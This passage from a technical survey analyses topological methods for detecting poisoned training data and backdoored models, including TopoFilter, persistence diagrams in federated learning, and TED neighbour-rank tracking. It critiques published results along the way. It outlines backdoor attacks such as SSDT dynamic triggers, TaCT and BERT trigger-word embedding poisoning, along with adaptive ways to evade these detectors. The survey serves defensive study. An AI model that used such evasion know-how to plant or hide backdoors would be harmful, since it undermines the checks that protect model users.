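That trade-off may suit a company with few records of rare faults, but it works poorly against an attacker. A cat labelled "dog" normally loses its edges because its neighbours are labelled "cat". If the class graph lists cats and dogs as related, those neighbours stay, and the mislabelled cat can connect to the dogs through them. In the digits example, if nines count as related to zeros, the largest component for the label 0 consists of the six nines and the two scattered flips. The algorithm then removes the nines, keeps the two flips and discards every genuine zero. Related classes in real data usually overlap, so the genuine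 examples would be more likely to survive, but flips between similar classes would survive with them.

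## Comparing persistence diagrams of datasets and federated updates

TopoFilter scores individual training examples by their neighbours. Persistence diagrams support a coarser check, in which the defender compares the shape of a whole batch of data, or of a whole model, with a reference. The procedure is much the same everywhere:

1. Turn the batch into a point cloud. The points may be traffic records, image representations or a model's weights.
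2. Compute the persistence diagram of the cloud.
3. Measure the bottleneck or Wasserstein distance to the diagram of a reference, such as a trusted dataset, the previous training round or the other clients.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The threshold has to allow for ordinary differences between clean batches. A defender with trusted data can draw many pairs of clean batches, measure the distances between their diagrams and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that about 5% of clean batches cause an alarm. The batches need to be the same size. Ten evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 give a loop born at 0.62, while a hundred points give one born at 0.06. The bottleneck distance between the two loop diagrams is about 0.56, although both are clean samples of the same circle.

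### Network traffic

Network security was an early use of this procedure. *A Review of Topological Data Analysis for Cybersecurity* (2022) describes work from 2016 in which Bruillard, Nowak and Purvine detected anomalies using the distances between persistence diagrams of NetFlow data (summary records of network connections). They were looking for unusual traffic, not poisoned training data.

In *Preprocessing Network Traffic using Topological Data Analysis for Data Poisoning Detection*, Monkam, De Lucia and Bastian (2023) applied topology to the data used to train an intrusion detector. Poisoned records in that data could teach the detector to accept malicious traffic as normal. The researchers hypothesised that topological properties help to expose subtle adversarial changes. They preprocessed the traffic with topological analysis, then applied an unsupervised learning algorithm, which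 needs no examples already marked as poisoned. They claim that this combination detects poisoned data effectively, so that developers can remove it before training. They followed this with a journal article, *A topological data analysis approach for detecting data poisoning attacks* (2024).

Comparing network traffic with a reference is difficult because clean traffic changes too. A new application or a nightly backup can alter the shape of the data as much as an attacker does. A convincing test therefore has to include both poisoned traffic and clean traffic collected after the reference, and report the false positive rate on the clean traffic.

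### Changes in a federated model between rounds

Federated training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server averages the models that its clients have trained.

In *Topology-Driven Defense*, Alipourjeddi and Miri (2025) compute a persistence diagram of the averaged weights after every round. They flag an attack if the bottleneck distance between the diagrams of two consecutive rounds exceeds 0.05. They also mention a different design by Ma and Gao (2024), who trained a classifier on the persistent homology of neural networks to detect federated backdoors.

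In the experiments, the attack comes from the server rather than from poisoned clients. The attacker adds random noise to the averaged weights in every fifth round. Alipourjeddi and Miri tested this with 10 clients per round on a synthetic set of 1,000 points, on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and gave the clients different mixtures of classes. On the two image datasets, a noise level of 0.05 did no significant harm to the model, 0.1 did some, and 0.5 made training diverge. The table gives the detection rate over 20 rounds, with the false positive rate in brackets.

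| Noise level | Synthetic data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.60 (0.02) | 0.55 (0.10) |
| 0.05 | 0.75 (0.06) | 0.75 (0.05) | 0.65 (0.15) |
| 0.1 | 1.00 (0.06) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.75 (0.18) |
| 0.5 | 1.00 (0.06) | 0.95 (0.15) | 0.85 (0.22) |

The first row is hard to explain. With no noise there is no attack, so any alarm in the supposedly attacked rounds is a false alarm, and the detection rate should be close to the false-alarm rate in brackets. On MNIST, the detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. The zero-noise detection rates are just as high in the longer runs, at 75% for MNIST over 100 rounds. For CIFAR-10 over 50 rounds, the reported detection rate at the strongest noise is zero, which Alipourjeddi and Miri call anomalous. Until someone explains these figures, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence that the method works.

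The test is also small, with four attacked rounds and 16 clean ones, so a single run can only give detection rates of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The synthetic results fit this, but the others would have to be averages over repeated runs, which the paper doesn't describe. On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.05, the reported rates amount to 2.6 correct alarms and 2.4 false ones per 20 rounds, so almost half the alarms would be false.

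Random noise at the server is an odd way to simulate poisoning, because anyone who controls the server could probably switch off the detector too. Malicious clients would change the average in a chosen direction, and could do so gradually. The method compares only consecutive rounds, so a change of 0.04 per round never causes an alarm, even though it can add up to a distance of 0.8 over 20 rounds.

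### Shape summaries from federated clients

Comparing clients with one another addresses poisoning more directly, because it can identify a suspect client. In *PTOPOFL* (Vomo-Donfack, Hoszu and colleagues, 2026), each client computes the persistent homology of its own data and sends the server a summary of 48 numbers. Forty count the components and loops at 20 scales, and the rest are overall statistics. The server calculates each client's average distance from the others and converts it to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean. It flags clients whose z-score exceeds 2.0 (1.8 in the robustness tests). A client with z-score z gets the trust weight exp(−max(z − 1, 0)), which multiplies its share in the average. The server also groups similar clients into clusters and builds a model for each.

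The main test simulates eight hospitals that predict deaths in the year after a lung transplant. Each has between 60 and 250 patients, and two flip labels. The final model's AUC was 0.841, against 0.790 for plain averaging and 0.829 for the best of the other three methods. Vomo-Donfack and colleagues state that the server detects and down-weights both poisoned hospitals, but they give no detection rate.

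Simple arithmetic makes that statement doubtful. If a share f of the clients are equally unusual and the rest are all alike, each unusual client has a z-score of √((1 − f)/f), and a group of that size cannot all score higher. For two clients out of eight this is 1.73, so the server cannot flag both at a threshold of 2.0, or even at 1.8. The trust formula starts to reduce weights at z = 1, but it leaves each of the two at least 48% of its weight. If half the clients are malicious, the limit is 1 and they can all keep full weight. In the experiment where half the clients flipped labels, the AUC was 0.771, which Vomo-Donfack and colleagues describe as matching undefended averaging.

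An ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, supports the same conclusion. When they put all the clients in one cluster, the AUC fell to 0.790, the same as for plain averaging. The improvement therefore seems to come from grouping hospitals with similar patients. Plain averaging has no such grouping to handle clients that differ for innocent reasons.

The summary may not reveal this attack, since flipping labels doesn't change a diagram of the patients' features. A malicious client also computes its own summary, so it can send a normal-looking one with a poisoned model. The server would then check the summary and include the poisoned model in the average.

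Vomo-Donfack and colleagues prove that the influence of malicious clients shrinks exponentially as their summaries move away from the honest ones. However, the theorem assumes this separation, which an attacker has good reason to avoid. Another weakness is that infinitely many datasets share any given diagram. This helps privacy, because it makes patients' data hard to reconstruct from the diagram, but it also means that a poisoned dataset can have the same diagram as a clean one. For instance, moving every point by the same amount in the same direction leaves the diagram unchanged.

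### Topology and game theory

The most ambitious theoretical treatment is by Ferrara (2025), in *Modeling by topological data analysis and game theory for analyzing data poisoning*. It starts with a measure of how fragile a dataset's shape is, the topological vulnerability index:

TVI(X, ε) = largest value of W(Dgm(X), Dgm(Y)) / ε over all datasets Y within ε of X

Here W is a Wasserstein distance between diagrams, and "within ε" refers to the Hausdorff distance, meaning that every point in either set is within ε of a point in the other. A second quantity, the topological influence of a single point, is the average change in the diagram when random noise moves that point.

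Ferrara then sets up a zero-sum game. The attacker changes the data to distort the diagram as much as possible, and the defender applies a correction to keep the distortion small. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Standard theorems guarantee an equilibrium if both strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoff is continuous and suitably curved. Ferrara does not show that distances between persistence diagrams have that curvature. Ferrara also assumes the attacker wants to distort the diagram, but a real attacker wants the model to misbehave and would prefer to leave the diagram unchanged.

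The paper states three theorems, and none of them gives a defender much to rely on.

- The first limits how far an attacker can change the diagram. If the total movement of the points, measured as the square root of the sum of squared shifts, is at most ε, the Wasserstein distance is at most a constant times ε. The proof covers points that move, not points that an attacker adds.
- The second concerns linear classifiers. It holds that the best attack on both accuracy and shape targets influential points near the decision boundary. The proof writes down an objective that rewards both properties and then observes that the solution favours them.
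- The third holds that adding a topological penalty to the training loss makes a classifier provably robust. Ferrara gives no proof and no formula for the degree of robustness. The penalty depends on the data but not on the classifier's parameters, so it adds the same amount to every candidate and does not change which one training selects.

The first proof also has a gap. It uses a version of the stability theorem for Wasserstein distances, with a constant that depends only on the dimension of the data. For example, a dataset might contain 100 pairs of points, with the two points of each pair 1 apart and the pairs far from one another. If one point of each pair moves 0.01 further from its partner, the Hausdorff distance between the old and new datasets is 0.01, but 100 components now die at 1.01 instead of 1. The Wasserstein distance that adds up these shifts is 1, and it grows with the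 number of pairs. The bottleneck distance is still 0.01, and Vomo-Donfack and colleagues state the theorem for this distance.

Ferrara's experiments, which are separate from these proofs, use four synthetic shapes with 300 points each, 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 6, and two small standard datasets, one of 178 wines and the other of 569 breast tumours. All four attacks move inputs rather than flipping labels or planting backdoors. The largest budget lets the attacker shift every feature of every example by about half a standard deviation, which is far more access than most poisoning attacks assume.

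Ferrara reports a detection accuracy of 0.89 for the topological method, 0.82 for an existing certified defence and 0.73 for statistical outlier detection, averaged over all datasets and attacks. Ferrara gives no false positive rates, and it is unclear whether the figures are for detecting poisoned points or poisoned datasets. Ferrara also reports a correlation of −0.78 between the distortion of the diagram and the loss of accuracy. Taken literally, this would mean that more distortion goes with a smaller loss, so the correlation was presumably with accuracy itself.

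The paper also lists typical traces of each kind of poisoning. It claims that label flips create short-lived features between clusters, backdoors create small persistent clusters, and clean-label attacks shift the death times of existing features. The paper tests none of these claims experimentally. The backdoor trace is plausible when marked images form a clump, but the label-flip trace cannot occur in a diagram of the inputs alone.

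### Which example caused the change

An alarm from any of these methods applies to the whole point cloud, because a persistence diagram does not show which examples triggered it. Leave-one-out comparison partly solves this problem. Ferrara's version removes each point of the suspect dataset in turn, recomputes the diagram and measures its distance from the diagram of the original clean dataset. It flags the removed point as suspect if the distance falls below a threshold.

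The method works when the clean data are the four corners of a unit square and the attacker adds one point at the centre. The added point destroys the square's only loop. Removing it restores the loop, and the distance between the loop diagrams falls to zero. Removing a corner instead leaves the distance at 0.21, half the persistence of the missing loop, so a threshold of 0.1 identifies the right point. If the attacker adds two points near the centre, removing either one leaves the other to prevent the loop from forming. Every distance then stays at 0.21, and the method flags nothing. The defender would have to try removing pairs, then triples, which becomes infeasible when an attacker poisons hundreds of examples. The method also needs the original clean dataset, and a defender who has a complete copy could train on that instead.

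Representative cycles are another partial remedy. A representative cycle is a closed chain of edges around a particular hole, and the usual algorithm can produce one as it computes the diagram. If a suspicious new loop appears, the defender can inspect the points on its cycle first. For components, the defender can list the points that belonged to a component just before it merged with another, which would identify an isolated clump of backdoored images.

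However, many cycles run around the same hole and pass through different points, so a clean example may lie on the traced cycle by chance. Finding the shortest cycle is a harder computation. If the poison has destroyed a loop, as in the five-point square, the suspect dataset contains no cycle to trace.

### The cost of computing the diagrams

Both remedies add to a computation that is already large. The algorithm uses triangles to find loops, and n points form n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 of them: 82,160 for 80 points, about 4.5 million for 300, and about 21 trillion for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The worst-case running time of the standard algorithm grows with the cube of the number of edges and triangles. Programs such as Ripser, which Alipourjeddi and Miri use, are much faster in practice, and a defender can ignore triangles above some maximum scale. But leave-one-out comparison still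 multiplies the work by the number of examples. For 300 points, it involves about 1.3 billion triangles.

Components take much less computation than loops because their diagram requires only the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the points. The sample code that Vomo-Donfack and colleagues print for deep networks uses this tree and fills in zeros where the loop counts should be.

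The other common way to reduce computation is to work on a random sample. Vomo-Donfack and colleagues use 80 points per client in the hospital test and 200 for image models. However, a sample can miss the poison altogether. If 1% of a large dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 80 has a 45% chance of containing no poisoned examples.

### Outliers and robust filtrations

The other main weakness of these diagrams is their sensitivity to outliers, as in the five-point square. Even a few accidental errors in a clean dataset may cause a false alarm. Robust filtrations reduce this effect by changing how the shape grows.

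The distance to a measure, mentioned earlier as a way to handle outliers, replaces the distance to the nearest data point with an average over the k nearest:

d(x)² = (1/k) · (sum of the squared distances from x to its k nearest data points)

At scale r, the shape consists of every location x where d(x) is at most r, whether or not a data point lies there. With k = 1, this is the union of the balls of radius r around the data points.

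A set of 100 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 forms a loop. With k = 1, the loop dies at scale 1, when the shape reaches the centre. An outlier at the centre lowers the death scale to 0.5. With k = 10, the centre's ten nearest points are the outlier and nine points at distance 1, so d is √0.9 there and the loop dies at about 0.95. The outlier therefore lowers the death scale by about 0.05, compared with 0.5 when k = 1.

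The guarantee behind this is a stability theorem that allows for added points. Write m for k divided by the number of points, p for the share of the data that is poison, and D for the largest distance between a poisoned point and a clean one. No birth or death then moves by more than

D · √(p/m)

For the circle, the bound is about 0.31, well above the actual change of 0.05. The bound stops being useful as p approaches m. With k = 10, ten outliers at the centre reduce d to zero there.

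Median-of-means filtrations handle outliers by randomly splitting the data into blocks. For each location, the defender computes the distance to the nearest point in each block and takes the median of these distances. If there are fewer outliers than half the number of blocks, most blocks contain none. The median then lies between the smallest and largest distances from the clean blocks, however extreme the outliers are. When the circle is split into five blocks, the outlier affects only one, so the median at the centre is still 1.

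This guarantee requires smaller blocks as the share of poisoned points, p, rises. The number of blocks must be more than twice the number of poisoned points, so each block has fewer than 1/(2p) points on average. The average must be below 50 points at 1% poison, 10 at 5% and 5 at 10%. Blocks that small can't show much of the shape of the clean data.

A filtration that resists outliers can also hide the poison from the detector. In the earlier example of 950 genuine zeros and 50 marked nines, the nines form a separate component in the ordinary diagram. Under the distance to a measure with k = 100, half of each nine's 100 nearest neighbours are zeros. If both groups are tight, d falls steadily from the nines to the zeros, so the nines never form a separate component. Robust filtrations are therefore better suited to building the reference diagram, where a few bad points would otherwise distort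 every later comparison, than to examining the suspect batch.

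## Tracking an input's nearest neighbours through the layers

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) looks for backdoors by following one input at a time through a trained network, so an alarm identifies a particular input, whereas an alarm from a persistence diagram applies to a whole batch. Mo, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (2023) and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

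TED screens inputs to a finished model. It does not clean training data or repair the model.

The method relies on a mismatch between what a triggered input looks like and how the model classifies it. A handwritten 9 with the attacker's white mark still looks like a 9, so the early layers give it a representation close to those of other nines. The last layers must place it among the zeros, because the model classifies it as a 0, whereas a genuine zero lies near other zeros in every layer.

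### From neighbours to a list of ranks

Before using TED, the defender collects m clean, correctly labelled examples from each of the c classes and stores their activations at a number of layers. For each new input, the defender then does the following:

1. Run the input through the model and note the predicted class and the activations at each layer.
2. At each layer, sort all c × m reference examples by their distance from the input.
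3. Record the rank of the first reference example that belongs to the predicted class.
4. Pass the list of ranks, one per layer, to an outlier detector, and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the reference set holds five clean zeros and five clean nines, and the network has four layers. The table follows a clean zero and a marked nine, both of which the network classifies as 0.

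| Layer | Clean zero: rank of the nearest zero | Marked nine: reference nines closer than any zero | Marked nine: rank of the nearest zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The clean zero's list is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the marked nine's is 6, 5, 2, 1. A defence that examines only the last layer gets 1 for both. The early layers reveal the trigger because they respond mostly to strokes, edges and textures, which an inconspicuous trigger leaves largely intact. The ranks also depend on the predicted class, so a mark that doesn't change the prediction raises no alarm. If a sound model classifies the marked image as a 9, TED looks for the nearest nine, and the list is 1, 1, 1, 1.

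Real clean lists vary more than this. Someone may write a zero so narrow that its nearest neighbour in layer 1 is a nine, which gives 2, 1, 1, 1. To learn how much variation is normal, the outlier detector is fitted to rank lists that the defender computes for each reference example against the others. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of layers in which the ranks of clean inputs vary most. A new list gets a high score if it departs from the average in ways that clean lists rarely do. A 2 in layer 3 can therefore be more suspicious than a 6 in layer 1, if clean inputs almost always have a 1 in layer 3 but often have a 5 in layer 1. A parameter α fixes the threshold by setting the share of clean reference lists that count as outliers, normally 5%.

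By default, TED uses only the convolutional layers. The small network that Mo and colleagues use for MNIST has two, so each image gets a list of two ranks. The lists for their CIFAR-10 network have 17 ranks.

### Why clean inputs should keep the same neighbours

To justify the method, Mo and colleagues argue that, at every layer, a small ball around a clean input should contain another clean example of the same class. The ball could be almost arbitrarily small with unlimited examples and a continuous network, but with a limited reference set its radius is the distance to the nearest example of the class. They also cite research showing that networks pull inputs of the same class into tighter clusters and push different classes apart. Their claim that a triggered input follows a more irregular path is a conjecture, which they then test experimentally.

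The toy example makes the early layers look more informative than they often are. Two photographs of cats may have little in common at the level of edges and colours. If the first layer ordered the reference examples without regard to class, the average rank of the first one from the predicted class would be

(c·m + 1) / (m + 1)

With ten classes and 20 examples per class, this is 201/21, or about 10. A clean cat and a triggered dog that the model classifies as a cat would then both start with ranks around 10, so the first layer could not separate them. The difference has to appear in later layers, where the network has begun to recognise dogs but the trigger has not yet taken full effect. On two harder image sets, Mo and colleagues found that clean inputs also moved gradually towards their predicted class, and that triggered inputs varied more on the way.

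The method fails if an attacker can keep a triggered input close to the target class at every layer. Mo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that attackers can adapt their attacks to distort the neighbour relations that TED uses.

### The SSDT attack

Mo and colleagues designed a backdoor attack, SSDT (source-specific and dynamic triggers), to defeat earlier detectors. A second network generates a different trigger from each image, and the triggers work only on images from one source class. The attacker also trains the classifier to label a triggered image correctly if the image comes from another class or the trigger was made for a different image.

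Many earlier detectors rely on triggered and clean inputs having separable representations in a single layer, usually the penultimate one. This works when the same trigger dominates the representation of every image that carries it. SSDT attacks use no common trigger pattern, and the backdoor depends on the ordinary features of the source class as well as on the trigger, so the representations of triggered inputs can blend in with those of clean ones.

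SSDT goes beyond data poisoning because the attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, which requires control of the whole training process. This fits a dishonest model supplier better than someone who slips bad examples into a dataset. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model classified 98.4% of triggered images from the source class as the target class. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 93.7%, compared with 94.5% for a model without the backdoor.

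In 2023, Mo and colleagues compared TED with four other detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% on clean training images. Half of the 4,000 test images carried a trigger that activated the backdoor. A quarter had no trigger, and the rest carried a trigger that didn't activate the backdoor because the images came from other classes. Of the other four detectors, Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between activations, performed best overall.

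| Dataset | Detector | True positive rate (%) | False positive rate, no trigger (%) | False positive rate, ineffective trigger (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | TED | 100.00 | 5.00 | 1.30 |
| MNIST | Beatrix | 82.50 | 4.55 | 4.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | TED | 100.00 | 5.50 | 4.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Beatrix | 90.00 | 4.15 | 46.65 |
| GTSRB | TED | 100.00 | 4.59 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB | Beatrix | 100.00 | 4.10 | 62.55 |

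TED clearly catches more of the attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last column is harder to interpret, because Mo and colleagues count an alarm on an ineffective trigger as a false positive if the model's answer is correct. But an operator might want to know that someone is submitting images with triggers, which ordinary users would not send. On images without triggers, Beatrix raised slightly fewer false alarms than TED on all three datasets.

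The advantage on traffic signs is also small, because SCAn, an older detector, flagged 99.5% of the effective triggers there with a false positive rate of 5%. It caught only 44% on MNIST and 36.5% on CIFAR-10. The other two detectors, STRIP and SentiNet, never caught more than 7%.

A later test supports the SSDT result. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, measured an AUC of 0.9996 for TED against SSDT on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with 20 clean images per class. Two of them had also worked on TED, so the test is not fully independent. TED did considerably worse against several other attacks in the same study.

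Half of the inputs in the SSDT test were attacks. If only one in 1,000 were, a false positive rate of 5% would mean about 50 false alarms for each attack.

### Other attacks on image models

TED performs worse than Beatrix on an earlier attack with dynamic triggers that work on every class. In the 2023 tests, TED caught 91.6% of the triggered images on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.0% for Beatrix. On GTSRB, the figures were 98.0% and 99.8%.

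TED seems to have been stricter than Beatrix about flagging inputs on CIFAR-10. Of the inputs that TED flagged, 99.3% carried a trigger, compared with 95.4% for Beatrix. If half of the test images carried triggers, as in the SSDT test, the false positive rates were about 0.6% for TED and 4.8% for Beatrix. With a lower threshold, TED would have caught more triggers but raised more false alarms. Mo and colleagues give no AUC for this attack, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the detectors would remain.

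Another test used TaCT, which plants a fixed trigger that works on one source class. TaCT matters more for data poisoning than SSDT does, because the attacker only has to alter training data. With thresholds that caught 99% of the triggers, TED wrongly flagged 2.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images and SCAn flagged 0.48%. On GTSRB, TED flagged 0.9% and SCAn 1.1%. SCAn was designed for this attack, but it needs about 50 triggered inputs before it becomes reliable, while TED can flag the first one.

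The third comparison used the composite attack, which builds its triggers from pieces of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, TED's AUC was 0.985 and Beatrix's was 0.969. TED's figure matches its result on a four-layer network when it used every type of layer. With only the convolutional layers, its default, TED's AUC on that network was 0.742. Adding the ReLU layers, which set negative activations to zero, raised it to 0.947, and adding the fully connected layers raised it to 0.985. On an 18-layer network under the same attack, the AUC rose less, from 0.949 to 0.985. Mo and colleagues therefore recommend using all the layers of a shallow network.

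TED does not need every layer of a deep network. When it used a random quarter, half or three quarters of the convolutional layers, its accuracy against SSDT stayed mostly above 90% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Using fewer layers reduces the number of activations to store and compare.

TED also worked on larger images, though its results varied more. Against SSDT, its AUC was 0.997 on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 0.930 on PubFig, a face-recognition dataset with 83 people. Both tests used 200 clean images per class, ten times as many as the CIFAR-10 test.

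### Text models

Mo and colleagues tested TED on BERT, a language model they had trained to recognise toxic Twitter posts. The attacks changed the model directly, by altering the vector that represents a single trigger word, so they were not data poisoning in the usual sense.

The researchers also changed the method to use the ranks of several neighbours from the predicted class at each recorded layer, whereas the image version uses only the nearest. They attribute this change to the network's architecture, but the small number of classes may be enough to justify it. With only toxic and non-toxic posts, half of the reference examples belong to the predicted class. If the examples were ordered randomly, the first one from that class would have an average rank of about 2, so a single rank provides very little information.

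| Attack | Detector | True positive rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding poisoning | TED | 92.1 | 21.0 |
| Embedding poisoning | DAN | 93.4 | 30.1 |
| Embedding poisoning | STRIP | 95.0 | 66.1 |
| Data-free embedding poisoning | TED | 94.5 | 19.0 |
| Data-free embedding poisoning | DAN | 93.5 | 21.4 |
| Data-free embedding poisoning | STRIP | 95.0 | 48.9 |

TED had the lowest false positive rate on both attacks, but it still flagged about one clean post in five. That rate would be hard to accept in a moderation system that handles ordinary traffic. It could be tolerable if the operator does no more than send flagged posts to a slower second check.

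### Access, clean data and false alarms

TED requires activations from inside the model, so a company that runs a model as an online service can use it, but a customer who only has access through that service cannot. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or whether there is a backdoor.

The defender needs clean, labelled examples of every class. In slides on the method, Mo and colleagues name this as a limitation and give 20 per class as a typical number. That amounts to 200 images for CIFAR-10, but at the 200 per class used for larger images, the 83 people in PubFig require 16,600 photographs. In one experiment, a detector trained on ten ImageNet classes also worked on ten others, with a true positive rate of 93.5% and a false positive rate of 3.5%. This reduces part of the burden, but the defender would presumably still need reference images from the new classes,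 since TED cannot find the nearest example of a class that is missing from the reference set.

TED also rejects clean inputs when the model has no backdoor. The defender sets the threshold so that a share α of the clean reference lists fall outside it, and roughly the same share of ordinary inputs will too. Lowering α from 5% to 1% reduces these false alarms, and the true positive rate against SSDT still stayed above 92.5% on all three main datasets. The defender can instead reject only inputs whose scores lie more than four standard deviations above the mean. On CIFAR-10, this rule caught 92.4% of the triggered inputs and flagged 0.7% of the inputs to a model without a backdoor.

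Some of these rejections may be useful because they catch ordinary misclassifications. If a model without a backdoor mistakes an untidy 9 for a 0, the image's nearest neighbours are probably nines in the early layers and zeros in the late ones, much like those of a triggered 9. TED might flag it for the same reason. Mo and colleagues do not report how many false alarms fell on inputs that the model had misclassified.

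### How topological the ranks are

Mo and colleagues call TED topological because the distances at each layer define open balls, which define a topology. The construction is standard, but the ranks contain information that the topology does not. Each point in a finite reference set has a ball around it small enough to contain no other point, so any two sets of 200 points have the same topology in the strict sense, whatever the distances between them.

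Stretching the space can also reorder an input's neighbours without changing the topology of the space. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the input lies at (0, 0), a reference zero at (3, 0) and a reference nine at (0, 2). The nine is closer, but halving the first activation everywhere moves the zero to (1.5, 0) and makes it the closer one. If the next layer doubles its weights on that activation, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before, so TED's ranks can change without any change in the network's behaviour.

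TED is more accurately called ordinal, because it depends only on the order of the distances. Le and colleagues criticise it for this, because a triggered input's nearest neighbour can be an example of the target class even when the input is far from all the clean data.

TopoFilter is more clearly topological than TED, because one of its two rules uses connected components. TED uses neither components nor holes, so the stability theorem for persistence diagrams gives it no guarantee. The evidence for TED is experimental. Mo and colleagues varied the layers but did not compare ranks with distances rescaled separately for each layer, so their experiments do not show how much ranks contribute. The improvement over single-layer detectors may come mainly from using many layers.

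### Applying TED to training examples

Le and colleagues distinguish data purification, which removes poison from a dataset, from input-level detection, which screens inputs, and place TED in the second category. Mo and colleagues assume that the defender receives a finished model and cannot interfere with its training.

A developer who does control training could still adapt the method:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset, backdoor included.
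2. Obtain clean reference examples from a source that the attacker could not reach.
3. Compute a rank list for every training example and delete those that the detector flags.
4. Train a new model on the rest.

The separate source in step 2 is essential. If the developer draws the reference examples from the suspect data, some of the "zeros" may be marked nines. Another marked nine could then have one of them as its nearest neighbour at every layer, get the list 1, 1, 1, 1 and pass.

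In step 3, unlike with new inputs, the network has already been trained on the suspect examples but not on the reference examples. It may represent familiar images differently from unfamiliar ones, so a threshold fitted to the reference examples could reject too many suspect examples or too few. The developer also has to decide whether to rank neighbours by the predicted class or by the label in the dataset. If the model has not memorised a cat labelled "dog", it will probably still predict "cat", and a list based on that prediction will look normal.

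False alarms also have a different effect here, because each one removes a clean training example. This may be acceptable if the removed examples are spread evenly, but less so if most of them are rare or unusual examples that the model needs.

TED would miss some kinds of poisoned training examples, such as those used in clean-label backdoors. A zero with a white mark and the label 0 looks like a zero in the early layers and is classified as a zero in the last, so its ranks give little reason for suspicion. Once the model is in use, the attacker puts the mark on a nine. That input has to move from the nines to the zeros as it passes through the layers, so TED could catch it.

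There are also reasons to test the adaptation. *FLARE* (2024) notes that purification methods based on latent separability generally use a single layer, and that advanced attacks can easily bypass them. Dey and Islam's experiment with flipped labels showed the same weakness, since the neighbour vote did little better than chance on the penultimate layer of the poisoned network. Earlier layers might still place a dog labelled "cat" among the dogs.

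In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested TED as a filter for training data, for forecasting rather than classification. Their models predict several series of measurements at once, such as readings from hundreds of traffic sensors. In the standard setting, the attacker plants triggers at 3% of the time steps and in 30% of the series. Forecasting has no classes, so the researchers clustered the representations and used the clusters in place of classes.

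*TimeGuard* rates each defence on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rises as forecasts miss the attacker's target by more and falls as errors on clean data grow. A score of 0.5 means no net benefit. Across three datasets and four attacks, TED scored between 0.467 and 0.618, averaging about 0.52, while *TimeGuard*'s own defence scored between 0.652 and 0.942. Against the BackTime attack on traffic data, filtering with TED raised the error on clean data by about 6% and left the forecasts slightly closer to the attacker's target than with no defence.

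Nguyen and colleagues explain that the poison affects only some of the series, so the representation of the whole example still looks mostly clean. The lack of classes probably hurts TED too, because it relies on comparing an input with examples of its predicted class. These results are a poor guide to image classification, where each example has a label and the trigger only has to alter the representation of one picture.

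There seems to be no published test on image data that uses TED to screen a poisoned training set and then retrains on what is left. The closest evidence comes from a different input screen. *IBD-PSC* (2024) describes a detector that changes some of a network's parameters and checks whether its predictions stay the same. Its developers trained a model on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, screened the training set with the detector, and retrained on the remaining images. Against three attacks, the detector found all the poisoned images with almost no false alarms, and the attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on the retrained models.

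## How neighbour tracking fails and how it has been revised

TED detects a triggered input only if the input's ranks change unusually from layer to layer. An adaptive attacker tries to prevent or disguise that change. Two 2025 revisions of TED, TED-LaST and TED++, repair different weaknesses.

### The first adaptive tests

Mo and colleagues tried to defeat TED themselves, using MNIST. An attacker cannot train a model directly against TED's ranks, because ranks change in jumps and provide no gradient. They therefore altered the training loss in three ways, each meant to break the assumption that a triggered input lies away from the target class in at least some layers. The altered models kept their accuracy and attack success rates above 99%, but TED still caught every triggered image, with an AUC of 0.99. One of the losses disguised only the first few layers, and the unusual ranks appeared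 in the middle layers instead.

These results are encouraging but narrow. MNIST is the easiest of TED's datasets, and the researchers gave each altered loss only one weight, so a stronger version might have done better. The losses were also rough substitutes for the ranks, so their failure could mean either that TED is robust or that the substitutes were poor.

Mislabelling part of a class had more effect because it breaks the assumption that a triggered input's neighbours reveal its original class. TED caught all the triggered images until about 20% of the class was mislabelled. At 50%, it caught only half of them, while the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. Mo and colleagues call this random guessing, although random flagging at TED's usual false positive rate of 5% would catch only 5% of triggered images.

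They reply that the attack is no real threat. The model's accuracy on the target class also fell to 50%, which makes the model useless for that class, and existing tools for finding wrong labels would easily detect that more than 20% of the labels in one class were wrong.

The first reason is convincing when 50% of labels are wrong, but less so at lower rates. TED's defender typically has 20 clean images per class. If accuracy falls in proportion to the mislabelling, a class with 30% wrong labels would produce about six errors in those 20 images. Six errors would stand out on MNIST, where a sound model makes almost none, but not on a task where a sound model makes four or five.

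The second reason does not fit TED's own threat model, in which the defender receives a finished model and a few clean samples, but not the training data that tools need to look for wrong labels. Even a developer who has the data may find the wrong labels hard to spot. Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack mislabelled more than 20% of a class, and whether a neighbour vote could find the wrong labels depended on which network produced the representations.

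### TED-LaST: separate detectors and weighted layers

*TED-LaST*, from June 2025, considers three techniques that attackers can combine, each of which breaks a different assumption:

- "Laundry" breaks the assumption that the trigger always leads to the target class.
- "Slow release" breaks the assumption that the model learns the trigger as one strong signal.
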